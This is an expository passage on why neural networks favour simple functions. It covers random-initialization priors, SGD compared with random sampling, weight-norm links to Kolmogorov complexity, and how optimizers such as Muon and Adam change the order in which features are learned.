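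Fridovich-Keil and colleagues' experiment with striped patterns fits this ranking, because coarse patterns account for most of the variation in natural images and the networks learned label waves most readily along them. Because those label waves oscillate, however, the principal-mode result doesn't directly apply to them. The kernel calculations by Basri and colleagues and Cao and colleagues give an order by frequency only for inputs spread uniformly over a sphere, which photographs are not. For image networks, then, learning low frequencies first is an experimental finding that the kernel calculations make plausible but do not prove.

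## Is the preference for simple functions present before training?

The kernel account describes how fast training removes different errors. But a network already computes a function before training, because its random starting weights turn every input into an output. In ReLU networks this function is usually simple, and several groups have argued that this starting bias explains most of the simplicity of trained networks. Others have found that gradient descent adds a substantial further preference for simple functions.

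### Counting the functions that random weights produce

Valle Pérez and colleagues drew random weights up to 10^10 times for a network with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units, and one binary output. They recorded each function the network computed as a list of 128 zeros and ones, one for each possible input, and counted how often each list appeared. About 3.4 × 10^38 such lists exist.

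Many functions appeared over and over in the experiment. If every function were equally likely, the chance of even one repeat in 10^8 draws would be about 10^−23, because the sample contains about 5 × 10^15 pairs and each pair would match with a probability of 1 in 3.4 × 10^38. When the functions were ranked by how often they appeared, the probability of the function at rank r was close to 1/(r·ln 2^128), or about 1/(89r). By this formula, the most common function appears over a million times in 10^8 draws, about 1.1% of the total, and the thousandth most common appears about 1,100 times.

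The formula fits the counts with no adjustable numbers, and changing the distribution of the random weights made little difference. The estimate that probabilities span 39 orders of magnitude comes from extending the formula to all 2^128 functions. Most of that range is extrapolation, since 10^10 draws can measure probabilities only down to about 10^−10.

The frequent functions all had low Lempel-Ziv complexity, and they also tended to have short Boolean formulas and low scores on two measures related to sensitivity. The highest probability at each level of complexity fell exponentially, in line with the bound

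P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b),

where K(f) is the measured complexity of the function f, and a and b are constants that depend on the network but not on f.

Probable functions should have short descriptions because we can describe a function by giving the network's design and the function's position in a list ranked by probability. At most 1/P functions can have a probability of P or more, so the position takes at most about log₂(1/P) bits. A function that appears once in 1,000 draws therefore needs only about 10 bits beyond the description of the network. The same reasoning applies to any simple procedure that turns random inputs into outputs, and Valle Pérez and colleagues took their bound from earlier work that had tested it on RNA folding.

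The argument doesn't prove that a bias exists, because the bound would still hold if a network produced every function equally often, even though no function would then be probable. The bound is also only an upper limit on a function's probability, so a simple function can still be very improbable.

### Bit flips and kinks

De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2018), in *Random deep neural networks are biased towards simple functions*, proved that very wide ReLU networks with random weights are biased towards one kind of simplicity. When these networks sort strings of n bits into two classes, the nearest string in the other class is on average at least √(n/(2π ln n)) bit flips away. If the flips are random, the number needed to change the class grows in proportion to n, and was about n/3 in simulations.

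| Strings of 1,000 bits | Random ReLU network | Function picked uniformly at random |
|---|---|---|
| Flips to the nearest string in the other class | at least about 5 | 1 |
| Random flips until the class changes | about 330 | 2 |

Before it is rounded to a class, the network's output is a number with variance Q across random networks. De Palma and colleagues show that flipping one of the n input bits changes this number by a random amount with variance at most about 4Q/n. If the changes are independent, their variances add, so it takes at least about n/4 flips before the total change is typically as large as the output and can reverse its sign.

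Flipping any bit changes a string's parity, so the proof implies that a random ReLU network computes parity with a probability that shrinks exponentially as n grows, even though a short program can compute parity. The bias at initialization therefore favours functions that change slowly with their input, rather than functions with short programs. The proof assumes an infinitely wide network, but the simulations agreed with it for strings longer than about 100 bits. In tanh networks, the number of flips needed to change the class grows with n in the same way, but the constant factor can shrink exponentially with the number of layers, so a deep tanh network can change class after very few flips.

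Holmes (2023), in *Points of non-linearity of functions generated by random neural networks*, also argues that a function's geometry captures the bias better than its description length does. The paper covers networks with one input and one hidden layer of ReLU units, whose output is piecewise linear with at most one kink per unit. A triangular sawtooth has a short description but needs many evenly spaced kinks. Random networks rarely produce it because most of their kinks cluster around zero. Earlier work also found that ReLU networks have difficulty learning periodic functions.

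The number of kinks depends strongly on how the weights are drawn. Suppose a network has 1,000 units and we count the kinks between −1 and 1. If the weights and biases all come from the same normal distribution, the expected count is 500. If the biases come from the interval between −r and r, and the 1,000 weights together form a random point inside a sphere of radius r, the expected count is about 25. The sphere makes each weight much smaller than a typical bias, which moves most kinks far outside the range from −1 to 1. Valle Pérez and colleagues found much less dependence on the weight distribution, but they recorded only yes-or-no answers on 128 inputs, whereas Holmes counts every kink in a continuous function.

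### Which architectures have the bias

*Neural Redshift* shows that the bias comes from particular design choices. The researchers drew random weights for networks with two inputs, evaluated each network on a regular grid, and measured the average frequency of its output, the order of the polynomials needed to build that output, and its compressibility. The three measures agreed closely. For ReLU networks, nearly every draw gave a simple function, whatever the depth or the size of the weights.

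| Component | Complexity of the random function |
|---|---|
| ReLU | low at every depth and weight size tested |
| GELU, Swish, SELU (smooth relatives of ReLU) | low, rising slightly with depth and weight size |
| tanh, Gaussian, sine | rises steeply with depth and weight size |
| More units per layer | no effect |
| Layer normalization | no longer depends on weight size |
| Residual connections | low at every depth, for all activations |
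| Gating | rises with depth and weight size, even with ReLU |

The ReLU's shape explains part of this. Doubling a ReLU layer's weights and biases doubles its output but keeps the same form. A tanh unit is nearly linear for small inputs and levels off at −1 or 1 for large ones, so large weights make it act like a switch, and several layers of such units divide the input space into many small regions. Layer normalization rescales the numbers in each layer to a fixed average and spread before the activation function, which cancels the effect of weight size. Residual connections let the input reach the output without passing through every nonlinear step. Gating multiplies two sets of internal values.

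The researchers also built a network with no preference among frequencies. It has one layer of sine units with fixed input weights, one for each Fourier frequency, and training adjusts only the weights that combine the waves. When those weights are random, the output looks like white noise. Gradient descent can train the network, but the researchers found it practically useless because it has no bias towards any level of complexity. Gradient descent therefore doesn't make every architecture generalize.

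They conclude that neural networks have no general simplicity bias. Each architecture is biased toward a particular level of complexity, which is low for the popular ones, perhaps because researchers kept the designs that worked. They also found that a network's complexity at initialization correlates strongly with its complexity after training. This correlation doesn't show that the starting function causes the final one, since changing the activation function also changes how the network learns. A later section covers tasks where a bias toward more complex functions helps.

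### How the starting bias affects generalization

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, tested whether a stronger starting bias leads to better predictions. Earlier studies could not vary the bias much, because ReLU networks keep it whatever the size of their weights, so Mingard and colleagues used tanh networks with ten layers of 40 units and the same seven binary inputs. Small initial weights put a tanh network in an ordered regime, where different inputs become more alike from layer to layer, and large ones put it in a chaotic regime, where tiny differences between inputs grow. When the initial weights had a standard deviation of 1, the tanh network had about the same bias as a ReLU network. When the standard deviation was 8, the bias was much weaker.

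The analysis uses the prior over functions, P(f), which is the probability that a network with random weights computes the function f. Bayes' rule shows how the probabilities change once we keep only the networks that fit a training set S:

P(f|S) = P(S|f)·P(f)/P(S).

Here P(S|f) is 1 if f gives the correct label for every training example and 0 otherwise. P(S) is the total prior probability of the functions that fit the training set, which is also the chance that a random network fits it. Dividing by P(S) does not change the relative probabilities of these functions, so if one was a million times as probable as another under the prior, it still is under the posterior.

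Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no errors, then tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit each training set, and a learner that picked one of them uniformly at random did no better than guessing. On simple targets, the strongly biased networks made far fewer errors than the weakly biased ones. This advantage shrank as the target became more complex, and both did badly on very complex targets. Across 1,000 random initializations, the strongly biased networks usually learned a function simpler than the target, and the weakly biased ones usually learned a more complex one.

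### Why the prior must fall so fast

The weakly biased networks still strongly favored simple functions. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions were about 10^25 times as probable as the average function. But the number of functions of complexity K grows as 2^K, and the preference was too weak to offset that growth. If each function's probability falls more slowly than 2^-K, the complex functions are together more probable than the simple ones.

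Suppose P(f) is proportional to 2^(−αK), where α sets the strength of the bias. The functions of complexity K then have a total probability proportional to 2^((1−α)K). We can compare complexity 20 with complexity 120:

| α | Probability of one simple function relative to one complex function | Total for all complex functions relative to all simple ones |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10^30 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 10^27 | 1,000 |
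| 0.5 | 10^15 | 10^15 |
| 0 | 1 | 10^30 |

When α is 1, the two effects cancel, and a random network is equally likely to compute a function at any level of complexity. Mingard and colleagues found a nearly flat distribution like this in the strongly biased tanh network. In the weakly biased one, almost all the probability was on complex functions.

A flat distribution is enough for learning because the training data eliminate complex functions much faster than simple ones. Suppose the target has complexity 30 and the training set has 64 examples. With α = 1, the target's prior weight is 2^(−30). The functions of complexity 128 together have a weight of 1, but only about one in 2^64 of them matches all 64 labels, so a weight of 2^(−64) remains. The target therefore outweighs them by a factor of 2^34. With α = 0.5, the target's weight is 2^(−15), while the training data reduce the complex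 functions' weight only from 2^64 to 1, so a learner with this prior would almost certainly choose a wrong, complex function.

With α = 1 and only 20 examples, the complex functions would also outweigh the target, since they would keep a weight of 2^(−20). The training set therefore needs at least about as many examples as the target has bits of complexity. This calculation is idealized, because real complexity measures don't give such neat counts of functions.

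In another experiment, Mingard and colleagues trained networks on 100 examples and discarded every solution whose complexity exceeded a chosen maximum. Error was lowest when the maximum equalled the target's complexity. As they raised the maximum further, the error of the uniformly random learner grew steadily, but the error of the strongly biased network hardly changed. The bias had the same effect as restricting the class of functions, which is how classical learning theory guarantees generalization, but the network could still represent complex functions.

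They also multiplied the prior at each complexity by the chance that the best functions of that complexity would fit the training data. This product closely predicted the complexity of the functions SGD found for several targets and training set sizes. The match matters because the initial weight scale changes both the prior and the starting point of gradient descent, so the network's worse predictions at a large scale could have come from worse training.

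On MNIST and CIFAR-10, larger initial weights and more layers also led to more errors. In the MNIST tests, larger weights made random networks produce more complex functions, and networks more biased toward simple functions had a smaller advantage when the researchers replaced 25% or 50% of the labels. They could not calculate the chance of fitting the data for networks this large, so the image results are consistent with the explanation but don't rule out an effect of weight scale on training.

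### From a prior to an error bound

The error bounds that Valle Pérez and colleagues computed from this prior apply to a learner that picks a fitting function at random, in proportion to its prior probability. If the training set has m examples and ε is the learner's expected error, then with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of training set,

−ln(1 − ε) ≤ [ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)]/(m − 1).

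In the bound, only P(S), the probability that a network with random weights fits the training set, depends on the architecture. With 64 examples and δ = 0.05, a network that fits the training set once in a million random draws of its weights has an expected error of at most 29%. If it fits no more often than coin flips would, once in 2^64 draws, the bound is 56%, which is worse than guessing between two classes. The bound holds for trained networks only if SGD reaches each fitting function about as often as random sampling would.

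### Architecture or gradient descent

In 2021, Chris Mingard, Guillermo Valle-Pérez, Joar Skalse and Ard Louis compared SGD with random sampling in *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost*. They argued that SGD behaves roughly like random sampling, so most of the preference for some fitting functions over others comes from the architecture. Mingard and colleagues rely on this result in their 2025 paper and describe it as a first-order approximation. Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, object that the 2021 estimates treat networks as infinitely wide, while practical networks have finite width.

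Chiang and colleagues avoided this approximation in 2023. Their method, Guess and Check, draws random weights for a network of ordinary size and keeps the network only if it classifies every training example correctly. Among networks with similar loss, those from Guess and Check did about as well on new images as those trained with SGD. They concluded that the architecture is the main reason networks generalize and that SGD is secondary. To explain this, they proposed the volume hypothesis, which holds that weight settings that generalize well fill a much larger part of weight space than settings that fit the data but generalize badly.

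Guess and Check uses no gradients, so any success it has must come from the architecture, the distribution of the weights and the data. But it works only on tiny training sets. Random guessing matches 16 binary labels once in 65,536 tries on average, and each further label doubles the number of tries. Networks with a suitable bias need fewer tries, but the number still grows exponentially with the number of labels.

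Peleg and Hein repeated the comparison with 2,000 small image networks for each method, trained or selected on 16 MNIST images of the digits 0 and 7. They found that Chiang and colleagues had put SGD at a disadvantage by drawing every initial weight uniformly between −1 and 1, a much wider range than usual. The large weights produced large outputs, so once a network classified every training image correctly, its loss was close to zero and the gradients were too small to improve the network further.

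| Method | Average accuracy on new images |
|---|---|
| Guess and Check | 82.8% |
| SGD, weights between −1 and 1 | 83.6% |
| SGD, standard initialization | 96.3% |

The scale of the weights doesn't affect Guess and Check, because rescaling a layer of these ReLU networks changes the size of the output but not the chosen class.

On this task, random networks that fit 16 images scored about 33 percentage points above guessing, without any gradient descent. SGD with a standard initialization removed almost four fifths of the remaining errors. Both sides can therefore cite these results. Mingard and colleagues' 2025 paper separates the question of why large networks generalize at all from the question of how to improve a network that already generalizes reasonably well. It addresses only the first, and accepts that SGD can add useful preferences of its own. The table covers one easy task with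 very little data, so it doesn't show how much SGD and the preference present before training would each contribute on a large training set.

Peleg and Hein also disagreed with Chiang and colleagues about how to compare networks by their loss. Scaling up the weights of a ReLU network that classifies all its training examples correctly can lower its loss without changing any prediction, so a fair comparison has to correct for scale. Chiang and colleagues divided the output by the product of the layers' norms, whereas Peleg and Hein divided it by the steepest slope they found at any training or test image. As width increased, Guess and Check networks of equal loss became more accurate under the first correction and less accurate under the second. Peleg and Hein therefore based their main conclusions on average test accuracy, which needs no correction.

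By that measure, wider networks did better with SGD but not with Guess and Check, and random draws fit the training data equally often at all widths, so the gain from width must come from training. Wider networks trained with SGD also had larger margins, meaning that the boundary between classes was further from the examples. When Peleg and Hein started SGD from networks that Guess and Check had found, test accuracy rose in almost all cases, even though those networks already made no training errors. Thus only a small part of the weight settings that fit the data generalize well, and SGD finds them more often than chance would.

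Depth had the opposite effect. Guess and Check did worse with every increase in depth, and SGD either did worse or stayed the same, so Peleg and Hein attribute the harm to the architecture. They don't claim that depth hurts when data are plentiful. Deeper random networks also fit the training data less often, which Peleg and Hein take as a sign of more complex functions. This seems to conflict with *Neural Redshift*, where depth did not make random ReLU networks more complex. Deeper networks could also fit less often because they more often give the same answer for every input, a tendency Peleg and Hein mention for random networks in general. The fit rate alone therefore can't show whether a prior is too complex or too simple.

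The gap between SGD and Guess and Check also doesn't show which part of training produces the advantage. It could come from following gradients, from the noise of small batches, or from a loss that keeps falling as margins grow, even after the network fits every training label.

### Small weights and short programs

Training often includes weight decay, which shrinks the weights slightly at every step. Musat (2026), in *Minimum Neural Weight Norm = Kolmogorov Complexity*, proves a connection between small weights and short programs for Transformers that apply the same layer repeatedly, have a memory that grows as they run, and store each weight as a multiple of a fixed step δ. Let N be the sum of |w/δ|^p over all weights w, for some p of at least 1. If every nonzero weight has the smallest possible size, N is the number of nonzero weights. The smallest N among these networks that compute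 a function f then approaches K(f)/log₂K(f) as the Kolmogorov complexity K(f) grows.

The proof converts networks into programs and programs into networks. A network with N small nonzero weights becomes a program if we list each weight's position and value. Each position takes about log₂N bits and each value only a few, so the program has about N·log₂N bits. To convert a program into a network, Musat stores the program in the positions of the nonzero weights, since choosing N positions in a large matrix can also encode about N·log₂N bits. A small circuit reads the pattern, and the rest of the network runs the program. By this formula, a program of a million bits would need about 50,000 weights of the smallest size.

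The looping and the growing memory are essential because they let the network run any program, which an ordinary network cannot do with its fixed number of layers. The theorem also describes a limit for very complex functions, so it gives little information about simple ones, for which the fixed overhead of the circuits is relatively large. The paper is a preprint, and Musat reports using language-model tools extensively to construct the proofs.

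Musat's theorem concerns the smallest weights that could compute a function, and the paper does not analyse whether training finds them. No training method can always find them, because a method that did would also estimate Kolmogorov complexity, which no algorithm can do in general. Musat also proves that the best solution under weight decay compresses the data almost as well as possible, but only if the strength of the decay matches that solution's complexity, which a person training a network doesn't know beforehand.

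The theorem also doesn't extend easily to random weights. Musat considers looped networks of increasing size whose weights are drawn independently from one distribution. If the expected number of nonzero weights grows without limit, the chance of a small total weight goes to zero. If that number stays bounded, almost none of the networks ever produce output. The paper leaves open whether the growing networks still favour short programs in some other way.

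Weight decay and random initialization can favour different functions. A looped network can compute the parity of strings of any length with one fixed set of small weights, because a short program can do so. But a proof by De Palma and colleagues implies that a random ReLU network with a fixed number of layers is exponentially unlikely to compute parity.

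## Does training itself move from simple to complex, and does the optimizer matter?

In most experiments, training goes from simple to complex. Networks first learn distinctions that a straight boundary between classes can capture, and they use averages and pairwise correlations in the data before subtler patterns. The reason is clearest in linear networks, where plain gradient descent learns the strongest pattern in the data first and then the others one at a time. In the same setting, Muon, a newer optimizer, learns all the patterns at once. Training is then faster, but the network can reach a different solution, which generalizes worse on some tasks and better on others.

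### An early linear stage

Arpit and colleagues found that the function a network computes becomes more complex during training. Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019), in *SGD on Neural Networks Learns Functions of Increasing Complexity*, asked how much of the network's early performance a linear classifier could explain. With two classes, a linear classifier checks whether a weighted sum of the inputs exceeds a threshold. Comparing its accuracy with the network's wouldn't answer this, because two classifiers can be equally accurate but right about different examples.

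They used mutual information instead, which is the number of bits that one variable reveals about another. If F is the network's prediction, L the linear classifier's prediction and Y the true label, the linear classifier explains

I(F; Y) − I(F; Y | L)

bits of the network's performance. I(F; Y) is what the network's prediction reveals about the label, and I(F; Y | L) is what it still reveals to someone who already knows the linear classifier's prediction.

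Suppose two classes are equally common and the linear classifier is right 75% of the time in each, so its prediction carries 0.19 bits of information about the label. If the network always makes the same prediction as the linear classifier, the linear classifier explains all of the network's performance. If the network is always right, its prediction carries one bit, and the linear classifier explains 0.19 of it.

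In the first passes through the data, a linear classifier explained almost all of the networks' improvement, on both real and synthetic tasks. The networks later learned things that it couldn't explain, but they retained the early linear classifier even when trained to zero training error. This measure of how much the linear classifier explains covers only the part of a network's output that relates to the labels, so an early network could compute a nonlinear function whose nonlinear parts don't yet help it predict the labels.

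### Averages before finer statistics

Simplicity can also describe which statistics of the data a network uses. For images, the simplest are the mean brightness of each pixel and the covariances, which measure how pairs of pixels vary together. Higher-order statistics involve three or more pixels. Refinetti, Ingrosso and Goldt (2022), in *Neural networks trained with SGD learn distributions of increasing complexity*, trained networks on a series of synthetic data sets that approximated the real data more and more precisely. Early in training, these networks did about as well on real data as networks trained on it.

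Belrose, Pope and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Networks Learn Statistics of Increasing Complexity*, reversed the experiment by training networks on real images and testing them on altered ones, which shows more directly what ordinary training produces. They reasoned that a network that uses only means and covariances should call an airplane photo a bird if the photo is given the means and covariances of birds. It should also correctly classify an artificial image that has the right means and covariances but no other structure.

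For the airplane test, they computed the smallest average change to the images that would give one class the means and covariances of another. For example, suppose each image were a single pixel, with an average of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.1 among airplanes, and an average of 0.6 and a standard deviation of 0.2 among birds. An airplane pixel of 0.5 is one standard deviation above its average, so it becomes 0.8, one standard deviation above the bird average. They also ran a milder version that matched each pixel's brightness but left the correlations between pixels largely intact. A photo of a dog matched to goldfish this way still looked like a dog.

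The artificial images were random samples with as much randomness as the chosen statistics allow. If the mean and covariance are fixed, these samples come from a normal distribution. Artificial MNIST digits made from means and covariances were easy to recognize, but the artificial CIFAR-10 images looked nothing like their classes.

Networks trained on CIFAR-10 passed both tests early and failed them later. At step 1,024 of 65,536, a ConvNeXt network assigned over 40% of the edited images to the class whose statistics they had received. Random guessing would give 10%, and a network unaffected by the edit would score well below that. Accuracy on artificial images that matched only their class's means peaked earlier and at a lower level than accuracy on images that also matched the covariances. On some data sets, networks early in training did better on images with independently drawn pixels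 than on real ones. By the end of training, accuracy on the artificial images had often fallen below 10%.

This drop in accuracy doesn't contradict the finding by Nakkiran and colleagues that networks retain their early classifier. In a real photo of a bird, the simple and higher-order statistics both indicate a bird. An artificial image has a bird's means and covariances, but its higher-order statistics match no class, so a network that relies on both kinds can misclassify it.

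Belrose and colleagues explain the order by expanding the loss around the average input μ. For a single input x, the expected loss is

E[L(x)] = L(μ) + L″(μ)·E[(x − μ)²]/2 + L‴(μ)·E[(x − μ)³]/6 + …

so each statistic of the data has its own term. The divisors grow quickly (the fifth-order term has 120), which keeps the higher-order terms small at the start. Training can then make them larger, and the researchers expect this to happen roughly in order. They offer this as an intuition, not a proof, since it assumes that the derivatives of the loss are well behaved.

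The same idea applies to text, where the frequencies of single tokens (words or pieces of words) and of token combinations correspond to means and covariances. If we represent the token at each position by a list of zeros with a single one, the average of an entry is the frequency of that token, and the average of the product of two entries from different positions is the frequency of a pair. Belrose and colleagues therefore generated some text from the frequencies of single tokens and some from the frequencies of adjacent pairs. They used both to test Pythia, a family of language models with 14 million to 12 billion parameters whose developers published copies saved throughout training.

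The models' loss on single-token text reached its lowest point before their loss on pair text did, which matches the order seen with images. Both low points came between about steps 64 and 256. The loss then rose until about step 1,000 and fell again, unlike in the image networks. This second drop is probably due to in-context learning, in which the larger models used the earlier part of each sequence to estimate the artificial text's statistics. In the 12-billion-parameter model, loss began to be lower at later positions in a sequence at about the same stage of training that the overall loss started falling again.

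### One component at a time

Both experiments show the order in which networks learn, but not how fast. To study the speed, researchers use a network simple enough to solve exactly. A two-layer linear network multiplies its input x by a matrix U and the result by a matrix V, with no nonlinear function in between. It can compute only linear functions, but its learning is nonlinear because its output depends on the product of the two matrices.

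If the inputs are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the data affect training only through the matrix of correlations between inputs and outputs. We can split this matrix into components, each linking a pattern of inputs to a pattern of outputs with a strength s (its singular value). In data about animals, for example, one component might link feathers and wings to flying and laying eggs. Simplicity here is measured by rank, the number of components a function uses.

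Let σ be the strength of a component in the network's own function, so that training should raise σ from almost 0 to s. If the component has size a in each layer, then σ = a². Gradient descent changes one layer in proportion to the remaining error multiplied by the size of the other layer, so da/dt = a(s − a²). It follows that

dσ/dt = 2σ(s − σ), and σ(t) = s/[1 + (s/σ(0) − 1)·exp(−2st)].

Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli published exact solutions for such networks in 2014. *To Use or not to Use Muon* (Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath, 2026) derives this one again for comparison with other optimizers. A component that starts near zero grows slowly because each layer's growth depends on the other layer, which is also near zero. At first, σ grows exponentially at rate 2s, so the time it takes to become noticeable is proportional to 1/s.

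Suppose two components have strengths 4 and 1, and both start at σ = 0.001. The strong component is 95% learned at time 1.4, when the weak one is at less than 2% of its final strength. The weak one is 95% learned at time 4.9. The loss, half the sum of the squared errors, drops from 8.5 to about 0.5, stays there for a while, and then falls to 0. During the pause, the weights are close to a saddle point, where the slope of the loss is zero but the loss can still fall in some directions. Smaller initial weights make every pause longer.

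The product of two layers creates this order. With a single layer, the equation would be dσ/dt = s − σ, and both components would be 95% learned at time 3. The mechanism also differs from the kernel explanation of spectral bias, in which the matrix K stays constant and learning speed depends only on the inputs. Here the weights start so small that K changes greatly, and learning speed depends on how strongly the inputs predict the outputs.

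### ReLU networks and attention

Bantzis, Simon and Jacot (2025), in *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks*, extend part of this account to deep ReLU networks with very small initial weights. Such a network starts near the saddle point where every weight is zero. They prove that the later layers are close to rank one in the direction along which gradient descent escapes this saddle fastest. Up to a constant, the strongest component of layer ℓ is at least ℓ^(1/4) times as strong as any other. ℓ^(1/4) grows slowly and is only 2 at layer 16.

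Unlike in linear networks, the earliest layers can have higher rank, and the paper gives a data set for which the first layer has rank two. Bantzis and colleagues conjecture that training then moves through a sequence of saddle points, as in linear networks, and that the learned functions pass through a gradually wider bottleneck. Their proof covers only the escape from the first saddle point.

Similar results exist for attention heads, the parts of a Transformer that set how much each position in a sequence draws on the others. Dragutinović and colleagues analyse a task in which each sequence contains examples of a random linear rule, and the model must apply the rule to a new input. Their model is a simplified form of attention without the usual nonlinear step. From small initial weights, gradient descent learns one head at a time, and each head handles one direction in which the inputs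 vary. The time a head takes to emerge is proportional to 1/(λ²ε), where λ is the variance of the inputs in that direction and ε is the head's initial size. If two heads start at the same size, the head for a direction with variance 4 emerges 16 times sooner than the head for a direction with variance 1.

### Muon learns the components together

Muon, which Keller Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, is now commonly used to train language models, including DeepSeek-V4. Like the correlation matrix above, the gradient of a weight matrix splits into components of different strengths. Muon keeps their directions but sets all their strengths to about 1. The theory uses a simpler version, spectral gradient descent, which sets the strengths to exactly 1 and omits momentum (a running average of past gradients that smooths each step).

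In the two-layer linear network, each component then grows at the same constant speed in both layers, whatever its strength. We have a = t until the component is complete, so

σ(t) = min(t², s),

and a component takes a time proportional to √s. The weak component finishes first, because it has less far to go. The table gives σ for the example with strengths 4 and 1.

| Time | Gradient descent, s = 4 | Gradient descent, s = 1 | Spectral, s = 4 | Spectral, s = 1 |
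|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.003 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1.71 | 0.007 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.00 | 0.05 | 4 | 1 |
| 3 | 4.00 | 0.29 | 4 | 1 |
| 5 | 4.00 | 0.96 | 4 | 1 |

Learning rates mean different things for the two optimizers, so the table compares the order of learning, not the speed. At time 2, gradient descent has learned the strong component and almost nothing else. Spectral gradient descent never passes through such a stage. At time 1, it has learned all of the weak component and a quarter of the strong one. It also avoids the saddle points, which is why it is faster.

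Strong components can finish first even when all components train at the same speed. In the attention task, spectral gradient descent also trains all the heads at the same rate, but a head for a high-variance direction needs smaller weights, so it finishes sooner. With long sequences, a head's training time is proportional to λ^(−1/3), where λ is the variance of its direction, so the head for the direction with variance 4 takes 63% as long as the one for the direction with variance 1.

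Dragutinović and colleagues attribute these results partly to earlier work by Bhavya Vasudeva and others, which emphasized Muon's benefits on data with some rare patterns. Gradient descent can take a very long time to learn a weak pattern, while Muon learns it at once.

### A bright pixel and a shared rule

To find out whether nonlinear networks behave similarly, Dragutinović and colleagues added one bright pixel to every MNIST digit, at a position that depended on the class, so both the digit's shape and the pixel's position predicted the label. They trained a small convolutional network and tested it on digits without the pixel, and on digits whose pixel indicated the wrong class.

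When the digit and the pixel disagreed at the standard pixel intensity, the network trained with SGD mostly followed the digit, and the network trained with Muon mostly followed the pixel. The SGD network still mostly followed the digit after training ten times longer. A linear classifier could decode both features from the last hidden layer of either network, so both networks had learned both features, and the optimizer affected only how much they relied on each.

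The researchers then varied the brightness of the pixel. After training with a faint pixel, SGD reached higher accuracy than Muon on digits without a pixel, but after training with a bright one, Muon did better. The linear theory accounts for this switch. A faint pixel is a weaker pattern than the digit, so SGD learns the digit first and the pixel much later. A bright pixel is the stronger pattern, so SGD learns it first, while Muon learns both together. The same switch occurred when only 90% or 95% of the training images contained the pixel.

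In this experiment, SGD favors strong features, which aren't always simple by other measures. Recognizing a handwritten digit takes more computation than detecting the bright pixel, which needs only a weighted sum of a few inputs. Yet SGD favored the digit when the pixel was faint. The size of SGD's advantage also depends on when training stops, because the comparison uses each network's best accuracy during training. Finding that point requires test images without the shortcut, which are often unavailable in practice.

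The second experiment contained no shortcut, but only one solution would work on new cases. A linear network had seven input sources and seven output destinations, each with its own layer, and one shared hidden layer. Each source encoded the numbers 1 to 4 in its own way, and the network had to map each number to a fixed output vector. Training covered only 14 of the 49 pairs of source and destination. The hidden layer was large enough for the network to learn each pair separately, without learning the one rule they all followed.

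Both optimizers fit the training pairs perfectly. The network trained with SGD also gave the right outputs for the 35 pairs it had never seen, while the one trained with spectral gradient descent did badly on them. The SGD network's hidden layer had a rank of about 4, the number of dimensions the task needs, and the other network's had a much higher rank. In the theory of such networks, this difference arises because a representation shared by all the pairs receives gradient from all of them, so under gradient descent it grows exponentially faster than separate representations do. Spectral gradient descent removes this advantage by making every component grow at the same speed.

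A small Transformer gave a similar result. It learned to continue sequences that counted around a cycle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 or −3. With SGD it could then count in steps of −2 nearly as well as in steps of 2, but with Muon, Adam or AdamW (Adam with a form of weight decay) it could not. SGD's advantage disappeared when the researchers used smaller attention heads, cross-entropy loss or layer normalization, or added fully connected layers. Large language models normally use the last three, so the experiment is weak evidence about them. Dragutinović and colleagues also note that nobody yet knows how to train at large scale with SGD, because training becomes unstable.

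The order of learning also depends on batch size. According to *From Parallel to Sequential* (2026), spectral descent learns features in parallel when each step uses the whole data set, but small batches bring back the order from strong to weak. When the gradient is a single number, equalizing its strength leaves only its sign. If the batch noise has a standard deviation ten times the size of the true gradient, the sign is right only 54% of the time, and the average step is 0.08 in the right direction. If the two are equal, the sign is right 84% of the time and the average step is 0.68. With enough noise, features with stronger gradients therefore take larger steps on average and learn faster.

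This weakens the contrast between Muon and SGD but does not remove it. Dragutinović and colleagues used batches of 64 images in the pixel experiment and 14 examples in the routing experiment, and the optimizers still reached different solutions.

### When the bias of SGD does harm

*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva et al., 2025) compares gradient descent with Adam on two-layer ReLU networks trained to separate two classes made up of normally distributed clusters. Gradient descent produces a straight boundary that passes closer to the examples than necessary. Adam produces a curved boundary that is closer to the best possible one, and its test accuracy is higher both on data from the training distribution and under some distribution shifts. The paper also reports that Adam generalizes better than SGD on several data sets that contain shortcuts.

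Dragutinović and colleagues found the opposite when the shortcut was a faint pixel, where both Adam and Muon could do worse than SGD. The two results are compatible if the outcome depends on whether the shortcut or the robust feature is stronger. When the shortcut is stronger, SGD learns it first and may learn little else, so an optimizer that treats features more equally should help. When the robust feature is stronger, such an optimizer learns the shortcut earlier than SGD would. The pixel experiment supports this explanation, since changing only the pixel's brightness reversed the ranking of the optimizers.

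The explanation would be more convincing if feature strength predicted the better optimizer on data not designed to test it. Using the data sets from *The Rich and the Simple*, researchers could measure how quickly SGD learns each feature when it is the only useful one, then check whether Adam's advantage appears only where SGD learns the shortcut faster. The cluster task needs a different explanation because it contains no shortcut. A straight boundary is too simple for its data, and Adam would help even without a distribution shift. Changing the optimizer may also do little when one feature is much easier than the rest, since Shah and colleagues found extreme simplicity bias with every optimizer they tried.

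Adam does not remove every form of simplicity bias. Rahaman and colleagues used it in their experiment, and the networks learned low-frequency waves before high-frequency ones. Belrose and colleagues trained most of their image networks with AdamW, and these still used means before covariances. In a simplified linear network, however, a common approximation of Adam follows the same equations as spectral gradient descent. A network can therefore learn low frequencies before high ones even when its optimizer removes the tendency to learn strong components before weak ones.

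Other methods directly target the order in which frequencies are learned. *On the Convergence Behavior of Preconditioned Gradient Descent* studies optimizers that rescale each step using the curvature of the loss. It shows that one of them, the Levenberg–Marquardt method, changes the rate at which each part of the error shrinks from λ to λ/(λ + μ), where λ is the corresponding eigenvalue of the neural tangent kernel and μ is an adjustable constant. If two eigenvalues differ by a factor of 100 and μ equals the smaller one, their rates differ by less than a factor of 2.

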